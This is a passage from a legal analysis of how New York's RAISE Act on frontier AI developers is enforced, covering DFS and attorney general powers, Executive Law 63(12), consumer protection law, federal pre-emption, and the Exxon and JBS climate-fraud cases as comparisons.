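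A second enforcer is more valuable than this criticism implies, because New York's attorney general could bring a case if California's lacked the staff or the will to pursue a violation. But the criticism does show that even the weakest version under discussion kept the New York attorney general's power to sue. When the bill passed the Senate in June, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* had likewise described her role as seeking civil penalties from large AI companies that fell short of the law's standards.

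The sponsors won several changes to Hochul's proposal. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, starting when they reasonably believed one had occurred. Repeat violations would carry penalties of up to $3 million. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) also describes two small wording changes: a framework must explain how a company "handles" risks, rather than how it "approaches" them, and must do so "in detail". These wording changes strengthen the case against vague frameworks, because New York's legislators made them to a text they were otherwise copying.

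The amendment omits one term in Hochul's approval memo. That term would have let developers describe the limits of what they knew when reporting an incident with a model that an unrelated party had modified. The omission probably makes little difference, since the Act doesn't stop developers from including this explanation anyway.

Both sides also had political money behind them. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was running ads against Bores's campaign for Congress, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that this had scared the governor. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for the governor. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. The published accounts of the talks focus on thresholds, penalties and deadlines, and give little reason to think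 the transfer of incident reports to DFS was a judgment on the attorney general's past work.

### How DFS and the attorney general divide the work

The amendment put an office in DFS in charge of running the Act day to day. According to the New York State Senate's text, the office receives developers' reports, writes rules, and must review the incident reports that developers file. It may also review reports from the public. From 2028, it must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymized incident information and any recommended changes to the Act.

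Some descriptions overstate DFS's role in enforcing the Act. The sponsors' statement at the signing said the new office would enforce the law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendment as granting "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". The rulemaking power is broad, but DFS can impose penalties only over disclosure statements and unpaid fees, so it must leave lawsuits over the safety duties to the attorney general.

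The Attorney General can investigate and sue without a referral from DFS, for example if a news report or a former employee suggests that a developer ignored its framework. The disclosure statements may help her office start an investigation, because DFS must publish a list of the large developers that have filed one, and each company must name a contact who answers questions about the Act from any government body.

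The attorney general has limited access to what developers report in confidence. DFS may share incident reports and risk summaries with other agencies, taking into account factors such as the severity of the incident and any continuing danger. It "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general "as appropriate", but it does not have to send them. The 3 June print had stronger wording, which required homeland security to give the attorney general any incident disclosure she asked for. The amendment also dropped her right under the June bill to see a developer's safety protocol on request, redacted only where federal law required.

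The transfer also moved control of the information from the attorney general, whom voters elect, to the head of DFS, whom the governor appoints. A governor who wanted good relations with AI companies could prefer that DFS resolve problems quietly, and an attorney general who wanted to bring a case might then learn of those problems late. No evidence suggests that Hochul chose DFS for this reason. DFS also has relevant experience, having regulated cybersecurity at financial companies for almost a decade.

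If an engineer tells DFS that her company concealed an incident, DFS may review the tip but has no duty to, and the attorney general may never learn of it unless the engineer contacts both offices. DFS could avoid this by agreeing to forward every report and tip to the attorney general on the day it arrives. But it could comply with the Act by considering each developer's report and forwarding none. The drafts cannot show which practice DFS will adopt, or how often the attorney general will sue over the reports she receives.

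## Executive Law 63(12) and the general laws against fraud and deception

The attorney general can sue an AI developer that misleads the public without a report from DFS and without relying on the RAISE Act. Executive Law 63(12), enacted in 1956, lets her sue any business over repeated fraud or illegality. Sections 349 and 350 of the General Business Law prohibit deceptive practices and false advertising. Unlike section 1427 of the RAISE Act, these laws allow injunctions, and they apply to developers of every size. The state's highest court is considering an appeal that could narrow section 63(12), and nobody has yet tested how that section would work alongside the RAISE Act.

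### The elements of section 63(12)

Executive Law 63(12) allows the attorney general to go to court when a person engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or shows "persistent fraud or illegality" in doing business. Its fraud prong covers businesses that mislead people, and its illegality prong covers businesses that break other laws.

Executive Law 63(12) defines fraud broadly to include any deception, misrepresentation, concealment, suppression, false pretense, false promise or unconscionable contract terms. An AI company that publicly promised to test its models and then didn't might have made a false promise. If it hid a known danger from customers, that could be concealment.

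"Repeated" covers conduct that affects more than one person as well as the repetition of separate acts, so a single misleading announcement to thousands of customers could qualify. "Persistent" fraud or illegality includes continuing any fraudulent or illegal act, such as leaving a false safety claim on a website for months.

The attorney general applies to the Supreme Court, which in New York is a trial court, on five days' notice. She can use a special proceeding, a faster type of case that a judge can often decide from written filings. The court can order the business to stop the conduct (an injunction), repay the people it took money from (restitution) and pay damages. Courts have also ordered disgorgement, giving up the profits from the misconduct, although the statute does not name it. Section 63(12) does not provide for civil penalties, so the office usually adds claims under other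 laws that do.

### Fraud without intent or reliance

A private person who sues for fraud must normally prove that the defendant knew a statement was false and that the plaintiff relied on it. The attorney general does not have to prove either under section 63(12). In a case against the American Motor Club, a state appeals court held in 1992 that false promises are enough even if the business did not intend to deceive.

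Section 63(12) covers "any deception" without mentioning the speaker's state of mind. Its purpose also differs from that of a private fraud suit, which compensates a victim and so requires the court to know whether the lie caused the loss. The attorney general sues to prevent deception in the market, and she can try to stop a misleading practice before anyone loses money. The New York Attorney General (2024) argued in an appeal brief that a statement is fraudulent under section 63(12) if it has a "capacity or tendency to deceive".

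The attorney general does not need to prove intent under Executive Law 63(12). This would help in an AI case, because outsiders would find it hard to prove what a company's managers believed about a model's safety. She would still have to prove that the company's statement was misleading, which her office failed to do when it sued Exxon under the statute and lost at trial in 2019.

Until 2016 it was unclear whether the office could sue for this broader kind of fraud on its own. The Appellate Division, First Department, answered that question in *People v. The Trump Entrepreneur Initiative LLC* (2016), a case about Trump University, a business that sold courses in real estate investing. The attorney general alleged that it had misled more than 5,000 students, over 600 of them New Yorkers, into paying as much as $35,000 each. Its advertisements promised experts "handpicked" by Donald Trump,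 but the attorney general said only one speaker at its live events had ever met him.

The trial judge had little choice but to dismiss the fraud claim under section 63(12), because the First Department, an appeals court, had written in a 2013 case against the broker Charles Schwab that the statute "does not create independent claims". On appeal, the First Department decided that it had made a mistake in 2013 by relying on a 1975 ruling from the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which had dealt only with the time limit for suing. The attorney general could therefore bring a fraud claim under section 63(12) alone.

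The court also gave the office six years to sue, instead of the three that apply to liabilities and penalties created by statute. It reasoned that section 63(12) does not cover a significantly wider range of fraud than earlier law did. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rule that the office need not prove intent or reliance, but it matters less now because the legislature set a six-year limit for section 63(12) suits in 2019. A suit for RAISE Act penalties would probably face the three-year limit, so section 63(12) could give the attorney general more time if a developer's breach stayed hidden.

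### People v. Trump

The most important recent test of section 63(12) is the attorney general's lawsuit against Donald Trump, two of his sons, his company and two of its executives. Moulton (2025) gives the case's history in *People v Trump*, one of three appellate opinions. The attorney general's office opened an investigation in March 2020, after Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen told Congress that Trump inflated his assets when it suited him. The office reviewed millions of pages of documents and interviewed more than 65 witnesses before suing in 2022.

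The case concerned yearly statements of Trump's wealth, which his company gave to banks and insurers to get better terms. In September 2023 Justice Arthur Engoron ruled without a trial that the defendants had committed fraud under section 63(12) by overvaluing assets by $812 million to $2.2 billion. The remaining six claims, which used the illegality prong, went to an 11-week trial without a jury. The attorney general had to prove the elements of particular crimes, such as falsifying business records and issuing false financial statements, and show that the defendants had committed them repeatedly. Engoron found the defendants liable on five of the claims and two executives liable on the sixth.

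In February 2024 he ordered the defendants to give up about $363.9 million in profits and pay $100.7 million in interest, for a total of $464.6 million. The largest item was $168 million that he found they had saved through lower interest rates. He also made several orders about how they could do business:

- Trump and his companies could not apply for loans from financial institutions registered in New York for three years.
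- Trump could not serve as an officer or director of a New York company for three years, and his sons could not for two.
- An independent monitor would stay at the company for three more years.
- The company had to hire an independent director of compliance.

The First Department decided the appeal on 21 August 2025, and its five justices split three ways. Justice Peter Moulton and Presiding Justice Dianne Renwick would have upheld liability and the business restrictions but struck down the payment. Justices John Higgitt and Llinét Rosado agreed that the attorney general had the power to sue, but found errors in the trial judge's rulings and wanted a new trial on some of the transactions. Justice David Friedman would have dismissed the case because he thought section 63(12) did not cover it.

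None of these positions had a majority. Higgitt and Rosado therefore joined Moulton's order, though not his reasoning, so that the parties could take the case to the Court of Appeals. According to the New York State Bar Association's *CasePrepPlus* (2025), the order canceled the disgorgement but upheld the findings of liability. It also left the business restrictions in place.

The justices disagreed mainly over private deals. The banks and insurers were sophisticated companies that had not complained, and the defendants argued that the attorney general had no public interest to protect. Moulton agreed that she must show a connection to the public, but he found one in the state's interest in an honest market. He wrote that a lender may have no reason to complain about a deal that paid well, and that fraud that harms nobody at first can spread through later transactions. He gave the mortgage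 securities crisis before the Great Recession as an example.

Friedman also thought the lawsuit looked like political retaliation, because James had criticized Trump while running for office. Moulton accepted that some of James's comments deserved criticism, but noted that the court had rejected the retaliation argument earlier in the case. An AI company could raise the same defense if an attorney general attacked it publicly before investigating it.

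Both sides have appealed. The New York Court of Appeals' *People etc. by Letitia James, etc. v Donald J. Trump* (2026), a procedural order from February, lists each side as an appellant and notes that Judge Halligan took no part. In April, Trump asked the court to overturn the finding of liability, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Appeals Civil Fraud Ruling, Citing Former Lawyer's Testimony Doubts* (2026). He cited a post in which Cohen wrote that he had felt "compelled and coerced" to give the testimony James wanted. The trial judge has since ordered the Attorney General's office to preserve notes from state lawyers' meetings with Cohen, according to Law360's *NY AG Must Preserve Cohen Docs In Trump's Civil Fraud Case*.

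The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when 17 other state attorneys general filed a brief supporting New York. Simpson (2026) summarizes the arguments in *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*. Trump's lawyers contend that the state had used section 63(12) only against persistent fraud or illegality that caused widespread consumer deception and harm. They add that his company repaid its loans in full and that the lenders and insurers made well over $100 million in profit. The 17 attorneys general reply that the law is broadly intended to stop fraud, and that many states let their attorneys general act even when the people directly involved have not complained.

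A ruling for Trump on this point would weaken some AI cases more than others. Consumers read a developer's public safety claims, so the attorney general could probably still sue over those. She would have more trouble with false assurances in a private contract between a developer and a large bank, especially if the bank was happy with the model. Cases about technical safety claims could often involve private contracts like this, because businesses are more likely than consumers to ask for such assurances.

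More than six years after the investigation began, the case still has no final resolution, and an AI model could become obsolete in much less time. But in November 2022, weeks after the attorney general asked for preliminary relief, Engoron appointed a monitor and barred the defendants from disposing of certain assets without notice. A preliminary order of this kind might be more useful against an AI developer than the final judgment.

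### Large awards when nobody lost money

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines, so Moulton had to decide whether the disgorgement was a fine or only the return of improper gains. He treated it as a fine because the money would not compensate any victims and the order made defendants liable for one another's shares (quoted in Above the Law, 2025). He concluded that a fine of almost half a billion dollars was excessive.

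Suppose an AI developer earned $2 billion from a model after falsely announcing that the model had passed a safety test. The model worked well and no customer lost money. If the attorney general demanded all the profits for the state, the company would argue that this, too, was a fine. She could answer that customers had paid for a safer product than they received, and ask the court to send the money to those customers. That would meet Moulton's first objection, but she would need evidence of how much less the model was worth without a passed test.

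Only two of the five justices adopted his reasoning, so it is not yet a firm rule. The Court of Appeals could restore the award, reject liability altogether or send the case back for a new trial. Until it decides, the attorney general has a weaker basis for demanding a very large sum from a developer whose customers have lost nothing, which should also weaken her position in settlement talks. Her power to seek an injunction is more secure, since the order left the business restrictions in place.

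### Sections 349 and 350 and the FAIR Act

Section 349 of the General Business Law is New York's main consumer protection statute, and section 350 prohibits false advertising. The attorney general often brings claims under both alongside section 63(12), as she did in the data security case against EyeMed. Sections 349 and 350 make the deceptive practice unlawful, and section 63(12) offers further relief if the business did it repeatedly, according to an appellate opinion on FindLaw.

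These sections add civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation under section 350-d (New York State Senate, *Civil penalty*, 2023). That is far less than the RAISE Act's $1 million, but there could be many more violations. If a developer emailed a false safety claim to 20,000 New York subscribers and a court counted each email as a violation, the maximum would be $100 million. The developer would object to that count and could also argue that the total was an excessive fine.

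Section 349 covered only deceptive practices until 17 February 2026, when the Fostering Affordability and Integrity Through Reasonable Business Practices Act (FAIR Act) extended it to unfair and abusive ones. *Businesses Beware* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, calls the Act the most significant revision of the state's consumer protection law in half a century. Private individuals can still sue only over deceptive practices, so the power to sue over unfair and abusive ones belongs to the attorney general.

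The New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025) contains the new definitions of unfair and abusive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand the terms of a product or service, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of understanding, inability to protect their interests or reasonable reliance on the business.

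Like the RAISE Act, the FAIR Act came with a chapter amendment, and Hochul signed both amendments on 27 March 2026. The FAIR Act amendment takes effect on the same date as the Act. It narrowed the law in two ways that matter for AI, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices*, a law firm analysis. The original text let the attorney general sue even if a practice was not "consumer-oriented", a requirement that courts had imposed under section 349. The amendment removed that provision, so the requirement remains. It also deleted a clause that would have counted injuries to people other than consumers as "substantial injury".

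Before suing under section 349, the attorney general must send the business notice by certified mail and let it explain in writing why she should not sue. The amendment also extends the time to respond from five business days to ten calendar days, according to the New York State Senate's text. The attorney general can skip the notice if she is seeking preliminary relief and finds that giving notice would be against the public interest, so a developer about to release a dangerous model might get no warning.

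The published text of section 350-d allows penalties of up to $15,000 per willful violation, or three times the restitution if that is more, only for misconduct in connection with an "abnormal disruption of the market" that leads the governor to declare a state of emergency. An AI catastrophe might meet that condition, but an ordinary false safety claim would not. Lent and colleagues give the same sums but describe their scope more broadly.

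In principle, the ban on unfair practices could restore part of the June 2025 bill's ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could now argue that releasing a dangerous model is unfair because it is likely to cause serious injury and its benefits don't justify the risk. Unlike a claim for violating a framework, this claim would challenge the release itself.

The argument has two weaknesses. A risk of catastrophe can be serious without being "likely", and most of the people a bioweapon or a large cyberattack would harm are not the developer's customers. The clause the amendment deleted would have helped the attorney general with the second. The unfairness standard better suits harms that users suffer directly, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot.

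### RAISE Act breaches as illegality

The attorney general could also use the illegality prong of section 63(12) to enforce the RAISE Act itself. Suppose a start-up with $200 million in annual revenue releases two frontier models without publishing a transparency report for either. It then loses control of one of them, a person dies, and the company does not tell DFS. Section 1427 provides no penalty, because the start-up is not a large frontier developer. The attorney general could argue as follows:

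1. **The company broke the law.** In the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the duties to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.
2. **These were illegal acts in business.** Section 63(12) does not define "illegal" or limit it to crimes. In the Trump University case, the trial judge ruled for the attorney general on a claim that the business had run an unlicensed school in violation of the Education Law.
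3. **The company repeated them.** It failed to publish two reports and concealed an incident.
4. **The statute covers this company.** Section 63(12) applies to "any person" and has no revenue threshold.
5. **The court can grant an injunction.** It could order the company to publish the missing reports, report the incident and release no more models without a transparency report.

Under the same argument, a large developer could face an injunction as well as the penalties under section 1427. The argument would also apply to duties that section 1427 leaves out, such as the yearly review of a framework. Section 63(12) lets the court stop the business activity as well as the illegal acts. An AI company might also face measures like the monitor and compliance director in the Trump case.

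The table compares the routes, assuming that courts accept the illegality argument.

| Route | Developers covered | What the attorney general must prove | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, section 1427 | Large only | One of four listed breaches | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Section 63(12), fraud | Any | Repeated or persistent deception | Injunction, restitution, damages, disgorgement |
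| Section 63(12), illegality based on the RAISE Act (untested) | Any | Repeated or persistent breaches of the Act | Injunction; restitution or damages if someone lost money |
| Sections 349 and 350 | Any | A deceptive, unfair or abusive practice, or false advertising | Injunction, restitution, penalties of up to $5,000 per violation |

A developer would respond that a specific law displaces a general one, and that using section 63(12) would give the attorney general the injunctions and the power over smaller developers that the legislature decided to withhold. The developer could also point out that an article of the General Business Law, as published by the New York State Senate, expressly connects repeated violations to section 63(12), while the RAISE Act has no such clause.

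*People v. Grasso* (2008) offers some precedent for the developer's side. The Court of Appeals dismissed several of the attorney general's claims over the pay of Richard Grasso, a former head of the New York Stock Exchange. The legislature had required proof of fault in the relevant nonprofit law, and the court would not let the attorney general avoid that requirement by bringing claims that lacked it. The case is an imperfect match because the dismissed claims did not rest on a breach of the nonprofit statute itself, but a developer would certainly cite it.

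The attorney general's best answer is section 1424 of the RAISE Act, under which the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". An injunction against repeated illegality was an existing remedy, because section 63(12) had been in force for almost 70 years when the legislature wrote that provision.

The developer could reply that section 1424 is literally about the Act's "duties and obligations", so it might not settle whether the separate section on penalties limits other remedies. The developer could also argue that even if the remedy is old, the illegality is new, because nobody had a duty to publish a frontier AI framework before the Act. The text of section 63(12) weakens this second reply, because it refers to illegal acts in general and does not confine them to acts that were illegal in 1956.

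The office has used the illegality prong before to enforce a statute that has its own penalties. In 2021 it accused the pet store Shake A Paw of repeatedly violating New York's Pet Lemon Law, which protects people who buy sick animals. Its brief, which Trellis (2021) reproduces, presents these violations as repeated illegality and addresses the store's alleged deception separately. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 755* shows that the pet sale law already allowed penalties of $100 to $1,000 and an injunction. The case is evidence of how the office reads section 63(12), but the office did not need that section to fill a gap in the pet sale law's remedies.

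The attorney general may have a better case against smaller developers than against large ones. If section 1427 is the only way to enforce the RAISE Act, smaller developers have legal duties that nobody can enforce, and courts are usually reluctant to read a law so that part of it has no effect. She also would not be seeking the penalties that the legislature reserved for large companies. The Act already has a working penalty for large developers, and the removal of injunctions looks more like a deliberate choice in their case.

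No court has ruled on this argument, and none can until someone breaches the Act. An attorney general who wanted a safe first case would probably sue a large developer under section 1427 and add a secondary claim under section 63(12). She could also avoid much of the dispute by relying on the fraud prong wherever the company had made a false statement. The text of section 63(12) lacks the RAISE Act's exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, though a developer might argue that the exception should apply there too.

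### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and called for legislation creating a single national framework.

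An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the RAISE Act violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. That is difficult while Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law that the Act could conflict with. The department could still argue that New York is unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, because developers publish one framework for the whole country.

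Congress could override the Act directly, but it has not done so. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. None had become law, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws.

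A future Congress might still override AI-specific laws while preserving "generally applicable" ones, which treat AI companies like any other business. The House's 2025 ban had such an exception. Sections 63(12), 349 and 350 would qualify because they apply equally to pet stores, real estate courses and AI developers, but the RAISE Act would not, since it applies only to frontier developers.

How much of the general laws survived would depend on the wording Congress chose. Federal law stops states from imposing cigarette advertising rules "based on smoking and health", but in *Altria v. Good* (2008) the US Supreme Court let smokers sue over "light" cigarettes under Maine's general law against deception, reasoning that the duty not to deceive is not based on smoking and health. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), by contrast, the court held that a federal law overriding state laws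 "relating to" airline fares, routes and services prevented state attorneys general from using their general deception laws against misleading fare advertisements. A federal ban on state laws "relating to" AI models could likewise block a fraud case about a model's safety.

If a court struck down the RAISE Act, the attorney general could still bring a fraud claim under section 63(12), because that claim does not depend on the Act. An illegality claim based on the Act would fail, because the developer would no longer have broken a valid state law. Developers would also no longer have to publish a framework, so the attorney general would lose some of the statements she could have shown to be false. Companies that wanted to avoid fraud claims could then promise less.

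Section 349 would also be weaker if Congress set its own AI safety standards. A business has a complete defense under that section if its conduct is subject to federal rules and complies with them, even when Congress has left state law in place. Section 63(12) has no such defense, so its fraud prong would be the attorney general's safest option against a developer that met weak federal standards but misled the public about its models.

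## Trials and rulings on misleading corporate statements: Exxon and JBS

The attorney general's office has sued two large companies over what they told the public about their plans for climate change. It lost to Exxon Mobil after a trial in 2019. A judge dismissed its suit against the meat company JBS in January 2025, but JBS settled nearly ten months later for $1.1 million. A RAISE Act case about a false safety claim could raise similar problems, because AI developers also make claims about risks that may never happen and about internal work that outsiders cannot see.

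### The suit against Exxon

The office began investigating Exxon in 2015 and sued in October 2018, according to Jenner & Block's *NY AG Strikes Out in Climate Fraud Suit Against Exxon* (2019). Exxon handed over millions of pages of documents during three and a half years of investigation and pretrial discovery (Ostrager, *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, 2019). Justice Barry Ostrager then heard 18 witnesses over 12 days. The state's lawyers included the chief of the Bureau of Internet and Technology.

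The main claim used the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, which prohibits deception in selling or promoting shares and other securities. The state does not have to prove intent or reliance under this law or under Executive Law 63(12), which the office also used. Under the Martin Act, it must prove that a false statement was material, meaning important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Two further claims, for common law fraud and equitable fraud, required proof of both intent and reliance.

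The dispute began in 2013, when some shareholders asked Exxon how it planned for future climate regulation. Two of them withdrew proposals for a shareholder vote after Exxon agreed to publish reports on the subject, which came out in March 2014. The reports described a "proxy cost of carbon", Exxon's estimate of what all future climate policies might cost per ton of emissions. In developed countries it approached $60 in 2030 and $80 in 2040. Exxon used this figure to forecast demand for oil and gas, and therefore prices. Its planners used a second, usually lower figure for the charges Exxon might have to pay on a particular project's own emissions. In Alberta, for example, they used the province's existing law, which taxed only part of a project's emissions.

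The state argued that Exxon had led investors to believe it applied the higher, public figure to every project. Insurance Journal's *Exxon Beats New York Claim of Climate Change Accounting Fraud* (2019) reports Exxon's reply that the state was confusing two numbers with different purposes. The state's evidence included a 2016 statement to shareholders by Rex Tillerson, then Exxon's chief executive, that the price of carbon "gets put into all of our economic models".

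### What "material" means

To see how the two costs work, suppose an oil project each year sells 10 million barrels, costs $500 million to run and emits a million tons of carbon dioxide. The company expects climate policies to reduce demand, so it lowers its price forecast from $75 to $70 a barrel, which gives revenue of $700 million. The $80 proxy cost is reflected in this lower price. The company also expects the local government to charge $20 a ton for emissions, or $20 million. Subtracting that and the running costs leaves a forecast profit of $180 million.

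An investor who believed the company also charged the project $80 a ton would subtract $80 million and expect a profit of $120 million. The company's forecast is 50% higher than that.

That difference is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The reasonable investor is an imaginary person of ordinary judgment, so the state does not have to show that the statement fooled any particular shareholder. An extra $60 million a year is almost certainly material if the company has only this project. If the company earns $20 billion a year, $60 million is 0.3 percent of its profit, and a reasonable investor might ignore it, especially if the government would not impose the charge until 2040.

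### Why Exxon won

Ostrager found that Exxon's statements were neither misleading nor material. Exxon had disclosed that it used two measures, and had written that its businesses included greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate". It had never published the amounts it used for individual projects, and had said that it kept such details from competitors. The internal documents therefore could not contradict any public figure for those projects. Ostrager also thought that no reasonable investor would have based a decision on speculative costs decades away.

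The office had told the court that it would call investors whom Exxon had misled, but none testified. The only stock analyst whose testimony it presented, Rodger Reed of Wells Fargo, had read the 2014 reports about a year after they were published and did not recall learning anything new from them. Reed did help the state with a research note in which he wrote that Exxon placed a proxy cost of carbon on all its future developments, which is close to the misunderstanding that the state attributed to investors. Ostrager concluded in a footnote that this point should not have affected Reed's overall view of the shares.

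The state's experts fared badly. One, Peter Boukouzis, estimated that shareholders had lost between $460 million and $1.6 billion. He relied on a colleague's study of falls in Exxon's share price after three pieces of news about official investigations and legal action. Only one of the three falls was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the price had not risen when Exxon published the reports that supposedly inflated it. Boukouzis also put the higher carbon cost into 27 of Exxon's internal models. Every project still had a positive cash flow, and he admitted he did not understand some of the models.

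During closing arguments, the office dropped the two claims that required intent and reliance. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York’s Climate-Change Accounting Case* describes them as the most damning of the four and notes that the state's lawyer gave no explanation. Ostrager wrote that they would have failed anyway, since the state could not prove even the claims that required less proof.

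This was a trial court's decision, so other judges don't have to follow it. Ostrager was also unusually critical of the state, calling its complaint "hyperbolic" and praising the diligence of Exxon's staff. A different judge might have given more weight to Tillerson's remark and Reed's note. But the lack of a single misled investor would have weakened the case in any court.

The lawsuit still harmed Exxon, because the state made scores of the company's internal models and memos public at trial. An AI developer might fear that kind of exposure more than a $1 million penalty, which could make it more willing to settle.

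### The suit against JBS

In 2021 JBS pledged to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2040. The attorney general sued its US subsidiary in February 2024 under sections 349 and 350 of the General Business Law. According to Morgan Lewis' *New York Attorney General Alleges Company Misled with Ads* (2024), the complaint alleged that JBS had no suitable plan and that no proven farming practices could get a company of its size to net zero. Keller and Heckman's *JBS USA Settles NY AG "Net Zero" Challenge* explains that the advertising industry's review body had already found the claim unsupported.

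Shearman & Sterling's *New York Attorney General Sues Beef Processing Company In "Greenwashing" Complaint* (2024) points out that the complaint did not focus on JBS's current environmental impact or on facts measurable at the time. That made the case harder to prove, because the state could not simply compare a published number with a true one.

Justice Andrew Borrok dismissed the complaint at a hearing on 10 January 2025, but gave the attorney general's office 90 days to revise it. He accepted that a company can commit fraud by promising a result it has no plan or no intention to achieve, according to Gordon and Caliendo's *New York Court Dismisses Suit Against JBS*. But he thought the complaint had not shown either. Kelley Drye's *NY Court Stalls JBS Greenwashing Suit* reports that JBS had worked with experts on a plan and issued a $1 billion bond linked to its climate goals.

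JBS had also changed "commitment to achieve" to "ambition to achieve" before the state sued. Borrok doubted that the new wording would lead a reasonable consumer to expect a particular result, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Court Dismisses New York Attorney General's Lawsuit Over "Net Zero" Claims*. He also wanted a clearer explanation of why a New York court had jurisdiction over the company.

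The office then issued a subpoena, and JBS produced documents eight times, according to Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million*. ESG Dive reports that the investigation found JBS had announced its commitment without a detailed plan and without assessing whether it could afford to meet it. The company neither admitted nor denied these findings. They address the gap Borrok had identified, so the office might have had a stronger complaint if it had obtained the documents before suing.

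The two sides signed an assurance of discontinuance on 31 October 2025. Climate Litigation Database's *People v. JBS USA Food Co* sets out the terms:

- JBS pays $1.1 million to a Cornell University program that supports climate-smart farming.
- It calls net zero by 2040 a "goal" instead of a "pledge".
- When it claims to be "taking real action", it names the specific actions.
- It reviews its consumer-facing statements about the goal every year for three years.

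The original complaint sought civil penalties and the surrender of profits. Advertising Law Updates' *New York Attorney General Obtains $1.1 Million Settlement* points out that, in the settlement, the office agreed that the $1.1 million was not a penalty or fine, and JBS did not have to substantiate its claims. The office recovered money from a case it had lost, but the terms largely followed the judge's view of the law.

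### Aspiration and present fact

"Our emissions fell by 10 percent last year" is a statement of fact that anyone with the data can check. "We will reach net zero by 2040" is a promise. Nobody can check the outcome yet, but the promise implies that the company intends to keep it and has some idea how. "Our ambition is to reach net zero" implies little more than a desire to get there. Under Borrok's approach, the state can challenge a promise by proving that the company had no plan or no intention to keep it. The state has much less to challenge in an ambition, particularly if the company has spent money on it.

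Courts in Washington, D.C., have been more willing to hear such cases. According to Keller and Heckman, the D.C. Court of Appeals revived a suit over Coca-Cola's sustainability advertising in 2024, after a lower court had dismissed it because the claims were too vague and aspirational, and a trial judge let a similar case against Tyson Foods go ahead in 2025. The advocacy group Mighty Earth is suing JBS in D.C. over the same net-zero claim. It alleges that the commitment covers only about 3 percent of the JBS group's emissions, according to Ropes & Gray's *Greenwashing Litigation Trends Update* (2026). Such an allegation is easier to test than a forecast because it compares the emissions the company counted with what it emits now.

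These cases rest on D.C. law and do not bind New York courts. In October 2026, New York's Appellate Division affirmed the dismissal of New York City's greenwashing suit against oil companies, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The city's consumer protection law covers only statements tied to selling consumer goods, and the trial judge had ruled that it did not cover the companies' general claims about investing in clean energy, as Ropes & Gray explains. The RAISE Act is not limited to such statements, so a developer's false claim about catastrophic risk could violate it even in a research post that advertised nothing.

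### How the RAISE Act's ban compares

The table compares the RAISE Act's ban on false or misleading statements with the law in the two climate cases.

| | Exxon (Martin Act) | JBS (sections 349 and 350) | RAISE Act ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Reasonable investor | Reasonable consumer | Not specified |
| Type of statement | Forecasts and planning methods | Long-term climate commitment | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management |
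| Good-faith exception | No | No | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| Main evidence | Internal cost models, investors' reactions | Plans and spending, wording of the advertisements | Internal test results, published claims |

A court would have to decide whose judgment determines what is material under the RAISE Act. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refer to giving "the government and the public" accurate information. The attorney general could therefore argue that the audience includes officials, who might care about a technical detail that an ordinary chatbot user would skip. A developer would prefer the ordinary user as the standard, and could also argue, as Exxon did, that hardly anyone paid attention to the document.

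A developer's own risk thresholds could be a good measure of materiality in a RAISE Act case, while share prices would be a poor one. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent on a test of bioweapons knowledge. If the developer publishes a score of 20 percent when the true score is 60 percent, the error hides the need for those safeguards. If the true score is 22 percent, the error probably isn't material.

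The good-faith exception gives AI developers a defense that Exxon did not have. Every current or former Exxon employee who testified in person at the trial denied knowing of any scheme to mislead investors, and Ostrager believed them. Under the Martin Act, their honesty would not have been a defense if Exxon's statements had been materially misleading. Under the RAISE Act, the same testimony could establish good faith, but the statement would also have to be reasonable, for instance because its author had checked it with the testing team. The RAISE Act does not specify which side has to prove good faith and reasonableness.

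The attorney general should have better material for comparison than she had against Exxon. Exxon chose how much to publish about its planning and left out the figures. A large AI developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If it redacts anything, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The summaries may still be vague, but the company can't avoid checkable claims by publishing nothing.

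### Two sample statements

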